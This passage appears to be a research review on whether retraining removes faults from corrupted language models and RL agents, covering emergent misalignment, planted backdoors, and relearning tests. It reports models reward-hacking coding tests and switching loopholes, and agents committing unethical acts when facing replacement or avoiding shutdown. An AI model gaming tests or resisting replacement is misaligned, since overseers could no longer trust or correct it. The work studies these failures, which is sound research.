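Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar limit without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes models misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to non-programming questions when the prompt told them to format the answer as a Python string.

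Mixing the good examples with the bad ones from the beginning had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were sound recipes for other dishes. The model always responded normally to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its responses were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead.

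So the good examples had mostly changed the model's behaviour in situations unlike the bad training. This fits Epifano's finding that corrected medical answers repaired a model better than ordinary conversations did. But Epifano tested the repaired models on general questions, so they might still have misbehaved in a medical setting.

### Chat training that did carry over

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *SIGMA*. They had Qwen3.6-27B write its own training problems from a document describing how it should behave. Each problem was a moral dilemma in a single chat message, and the problems came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. The model graded its own answers. They then trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on the model's best answers and another by GRPO, and tested both on agentic tasks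 that were not in the training.

| Test (lower is better) | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical acts by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Pursuit of goals such as avoiding shutdown | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests that need tools | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |

Chat training can therefore greatly change agentic behaviour, and its content probably matters more than its format. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model with only a general reward for following the document, compliance with harmful requests rose to 26.7. However, the model had never learned to hack, so the experiment shows that good behaviour can spread from chat to agentic tasks, but doesn't show that it can replace a fault already learned there.

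Good behaviour may also be inherently harder to generalise than bad behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents that imitated a teacher who did the same tasks but ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new ones. According to the paper, this is because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. Correcting a model on a few tasks will therefore probably spread less readily than the fault did.

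### Does on-policy training protect the fault?

The training method may also affect how far a correction spreads, because reinforcement learning of language models is usually on-policy and supervised fine-tuning usually is not. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model many times with each method on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model learned the new task and kept nearly all its earlier abilities, even without a penalty for leaving the starting policy. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached the same level on the new task only by losing some of those abilities.

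The loss depended mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task's prompts had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in the loss in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. They prove, for a simplified setting, that policy gradient ends at the fully rewarded policy closest to the one it started from. Suppose a corrupted model hacks 90% of the time, uses a short honest method 9% of the time and a long one 1%, and the corrected reward is 1 for either honest method. Policy gradient would lead the model to use the short method 90% of the time and the long one 10%, the same ratio as before. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the long method would move the model much further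 from its starting policy, to using that method every time.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and included two sets of safety questions in their tests of lost abilities. They found that supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. *TMS* (2026) similarly reports much of the benefit without any reward, provided the training answers are updated as the model changes. Answers from another source can do damage even if they are all correct. In the simple model analysed by *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), fine-tuning also fits the style of the answers, which disturbs earlier learning.

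This explanation would hold even if the earlier behaviour were bad. If training starts from a corrupted model, the theorem implies that it favours the rewarded policy closest to the corrupted one. On-policy training might then repair the answers to the training prompts and preserve the fault everywhere else. The SIGMA results are consistent with this, since GRPO removed less of the bad behaviour than supervised fine-tuning in two of the three tests. But both copies learned from the model's own answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy data. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, and a learned fault might survive just as well.

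A fault may also be less protected than a skill, because a badly corrupted model has to change a great deal even on the training prompts. In the simplified setting, the smallest KL divergence that removes all bad answers is −ln p, where p is the initial share of good answers. This is 0.1 if 90% of the answers are already good, but 3.2 if only 4% are. A shift that large would probably alter behaviour elsewhere too, although it might remove useful skills along with the hacking.

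Chen and colleagues also found an exception in a simulation. When the starting policy had a single peak (it concentrated on one kind of answer), reinforcement learning erased slightly more of the old behaviour than supervised fine-tuning did. When the policy had two peaks, reinforcement learning kept the old peak almost intact. A model that nearly always hacks may be closer to the single-peaked case, and the goal of a repair is to make it forget the old behaviour.

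On-policy training on one task can also change behavior on another. After fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of its passing solutions to the programming problems. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic task alone raised this to 17%. If on-policy training can spread a fault to another task, it may be able to spread a correction too. None of these studies tested this directly by repairing the same corrupted model with each method on one task and then measuring hacking on others.

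*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only those in the demonstrations. If the corruption persists and the grader still accepts a hack, reinforcement learning would therefore strengthen the hack too. Fine-tuning on honest demonstrations would not, though resuming reinforcement learning with the same grader could. If the corruption has ended, the hack no longer earns reward on the training prompts. The safest course is then to make those prompts as varied as the situations in which the model might still use the hack, including the coding and agentic tasks where it learned to hack.

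## Can anyone tell that the repair is complete?

After seven clean visits to the faulty action, the two-action agent behaves as well as one that never received a wrong reward. But its estimate for that action is still 0.48, and one more false reward of 1 would raise it to 0.53 and bring the fault back. A new agent would need seven false rewards to develop the same fault. Anyone can look up the estimate in a value table, but engineers working with a neural network have to judge the repair by indirect tests, and every test so far can miss leftover errors.

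### What good behaviour leaves open

A behaviour test covers only the conditions that someone thought to try, so a model can pass in chat and still misbehave when it uses tools. Even a test under the right conditions may miss the problem if it samples too few answers. After Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, compared with almost none without the prompt. At that rate, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

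The exact wording of a prompt can matter too. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that told it to. It trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. On unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the exact training prompt, but none were under a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. Engineers need the exact training prompts to run this test, which is a reason to keep a copy of the faulty training environment after the fix.

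A fault can also change into one the test doesn't cover. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file, whenever a trigger appeared. They then trained the same agents to take a different triggered action. In some agents, the old trigger set off the new action. Those agents would have passed a check for the original action alone, much as the penalised models passed a monitor that couldn't detect their new hack.

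### A clean model for comparison

The strictest test compares the repaired model with one that never had the fault. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a removal complete if the two models give the same outputs on both clean and corrupted inputs. An engineer who had the clean model would seldom need the repaired one, so researchers use this comparison to validate a repair method on models small enough to retrain. Developers then have to hope that the method works equally well on a large model.

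For an on-policy agent, building the clean model requires rerunning the environment as well as the training. Two clean runs also differ by chance, so a repaired agent can be expected to match a clean one only to within that variation.

Other tests need less computation and look for traces of particular data. Gong and colleagues used one such test, an auditing program, on TrajDeleter. Ye and colleagues tried to reconstruct a 5-by-5 grid that the agent was meant to forget, and recovered half of it before unlearning but less afterwards. These tests show whether an agent has forgotten certain experience, not whether its values are right. If other records contain the same false reward, the agent can pass the audit and still overrate the faulty action. The agent's rewards can't show whether its values are right either, because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

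### Inspecting the value estimates

For a state-action pair that ends the episode, an engineer can compare the estimate with the corrected reward. Earlier pairs are harder to check because their correct values depend on everything that follows. One shortcut is to measure the Bellman error, the average gap between an estimate and its target, r + γQ(s',a'). If this error is zero at every pair under the corrected reward, every estimate is right for the current policy.

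Anything short of that proves much less, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show. Let Δ be the value error, the difference between an estimate and the correct value. The Bellman error is then

ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s',a')]

The Bellman error compares each estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a table in which every estimate is 100 too high has a Bellman error of only 1, the same as the average for a table whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. A false reward tends to push a whole chain of estimates in one direction, so the Bellman error can be small even when the repair is far from complete.

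Missing data can hide the error completely. In the running example, the agent values the earlier move at 0.9 and the faulty action at 1. If the engineer's records include the earlier move but not the faulty action, the only Bellman error they can compute is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, although the correct value of the move is 0.45. So the check is least reliable when the agent has been avoiding the affected pairs. The problem also occurs on standard benchmark tasks, where Fujimoto and colleagues found that a method designed to minimise the Bellman error had the lowest Bellman error but produced less accurate values than an ordinary iterative method did, even with a million on-policy transitions.

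A sounder check is to start episodes at the affected state-action pairs, add up the corrected rewards and compare the totals with the estimates. This requires a simulator or pairs that are safe to revisit. It also requires a trustworthy reward, because when the corruption persists, the wrong estimates pass every check against the live reward. Models trained with GRPO have no value estimates to inspect.

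### Do planted behaviours survive?

Much of the evidence on language models comes from behaviours that researchers planted so that they would know what to look for. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that some planted behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise more precisely what triggers the behaviour.

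In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a small model, Gemini Nano 1.8B. They planted a coding answer containing a fixed encryption key. After further fine-tuning on ordinary coding examples, the model's answers contained no part of the key. The model's perplexity on the planted answer was above 750, compared with close to 1 for text a model has memorized.

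Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that their planted answer was unlike the data in the later fine-tuning, whereas the behaviours in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety data. It isn't obvious why being unlike the data should make a behaviour easier to remove, since Epifano's models recovered better when the corrective examples were close to the fault. The second, more convincing explanation is that the two studies measured removal differently. Lin and colleagues counted the behaviour as present only if the model reproduced the same key, while Hubinger and colleagues counted a set phrase or any vulnerable code. A model that still wrote insecure code but with a different key would therefore look repaired by Lin and colleagues' measure.

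*Selective Amnesia* (2022) argues that fine-tuning on clean data can fail because a model with a planted behaviour already does well on that data, so its loss is small and training hardly changes its parameters. GRPO stalls in a similar way when every answer in a group earns the same reward. *BACKDOORL* (2021) and *BAFFLE* (2022) found that planted behaviours in reinforcement learning agents also largely survived further training on clean data.

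The 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that both outcomes are common. Training agents that had a planted behaviour to then learn an unrelated triggered behaviour erased about 56% of the planted ones. When the researchers then trained the new behaviour away, the original fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. But part of the original mechanism can remain. In one repaired agent, the intermediate layers still favoured words connected with the old trigger, although the agent no longer acted on it.

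### How quickly the fault returns

A relearning test checks whether such remnants matter. The tester briefly retrains a copy of the repaired model on a few corrupted samples and measures how fast the fault comes back. Zhu and colleagues did this with image classifiers that had learned to give a chosen wrong label whenever a trigger appeared. They retrained on one to five corrupted images and a few clean ones. The table averages over ten kinds of planted behaviour, which worked 97% of the time before clean-up.

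| Clean-up | Success of the planted behaviour afterwards | After retraining on 1–5 corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| SAU (earlier method) | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF (earlier method) | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| PAM (earlier method) | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU (their method) | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on real corrupted images with correct labels | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The last row supports correcting bad examples where someone can find them, but even this treatment failed for one of the ten behaviours, with success rising from 2.6% to 70.8%. BI-BAU does nearly as well without the corrupted images, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about six percentage points. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it on language models.

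On one planted behaviour, the networks repaired with SAU and BI-BAU resembled the corrupted network almost equally in their internal activity, with similarity scores of 0.1765 and 0.1764. But after the brief retraining, the behaviour succeeded 96.1% of the time in the SAU model and 12.8% in the BI-BAU model, so an internal measure like this can't replace the relearning test.

Relearning tests can make unlearning look less complete than it is, because the retraining can teach the model the knowledge that the test is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) discuss a model whose accuracy on hazardous biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning. Training on five samples of other material raised it to 62.4%. Some of the recovery in such tests may be new learning rather than the return of hidden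 knowledge. When Feng and colleagues trained another model on questions about some invented authors, it also improved on questions about different invented authors, whom it could not have known.

The remedy is to give a clean model the same retraining and compare the results. *UnAct* (2026) includes this control for image classifiers that had unlearned one class of images. After five steps of retraining with five of the forgotten images per step, accuracy on the class was 87.3% for one unlearning method, 33.6% for another and 0.0% for a clean model that had not previously been trained on the class, so neither method had really deleted it. The number of images per step also matters, because with one image per step, the retraining damaged the clean model so badly that the results were meaningless.

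Forgotten content can return even without any corrupted samples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless text restored forgotten material when the text had the same form but different names, but not when it had the same names in a different form. Later training might therefore reverse a repair even if every reward and every example is correct.

### A relearning test on a reward hacker

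Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closest to testing this kind of repair. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. By step 180, the model was hacking in about 40% of its answers. They then switched a copy to the correct reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and honest solutions recovered.

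When the faulty tests were restored after 80 steps of correct rewards, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level. The correct rewards had changed the policy without returning the model to its earlier state.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much of the fault was hidden. The repaired model still hacked 3% of the time, so a group of 16 answers would have a 39% chance of containing a hack that GRPO could strengthen. The repaired model had also already trained on programming for 260 steps. A fairer control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on the correct reward alone.

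Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model recognised the whole trick in about 74% of them before the correction and 71% at the end of it. Under random rewards, the share fell back towards 15%, the level of an honest model. This knowledge isn't necessarily a fault, since a good code reviewer needs it too, but it predicted hacking while the reward was still faulty. Among models that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that scored high on this test were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that scored low.

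When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third. Within 60 steps it was using that loophole in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which one was left open, so hacking ended up more common than before the partial fix.

No comparable relearning test seems to exist for agents that store value estimates. A tester could easily run one on a copy of a small agent by restoring the old corrupted reward, counting the visits with that reward until the agent prefers the faulty action, and comparing the count with a new agent's.

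### How much proof each view needs

When training will continue, the reward is the main thing to verify. If the reward is correct for every state-action pair the agent visits, a relapse soon corrects itself, and a fault that only false rewards could revive does little harm. If one loophole remains, further training can revive the fault, just as a relearning test tries to do. On Beigi and colleagues' figures, the engineer would then have about 22 steps to notice the relapse, not 164.

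Blocking some of the agent's exploration means that nobody needs to prove the repair is complete until they want to lift the block. The agent's good behaviour under the block isn't evidence that the repair is complete, because the block produced that behaviour.

Discarding everything the agent learned after the corruption began requires knowing when it began, rather than proving that it has been removed. Behaviour tests on saved copies can put that date too late. To check the date, an engineer could briefly train several saved copies on the old faulty reward and look for the earliest one that relapses unusually fast. If no date can be found, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a compromise, which is to suppress the behaviour and then train a new network from random parameters to copy the suppressed model. The new network needs as many training steps as the old one did.

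Direct editing depends most on verification, because it keeps the parameters that held the fault and assumes the fault is gone. An engineer who edits a model should test it under the original training conditions and compare its relearning speed with that of a clean model, at least on a smaller version. The request to edit should also be checked, because people can abuse unlearning requests to make a model worse. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing the agent before and after it unlearns anything.
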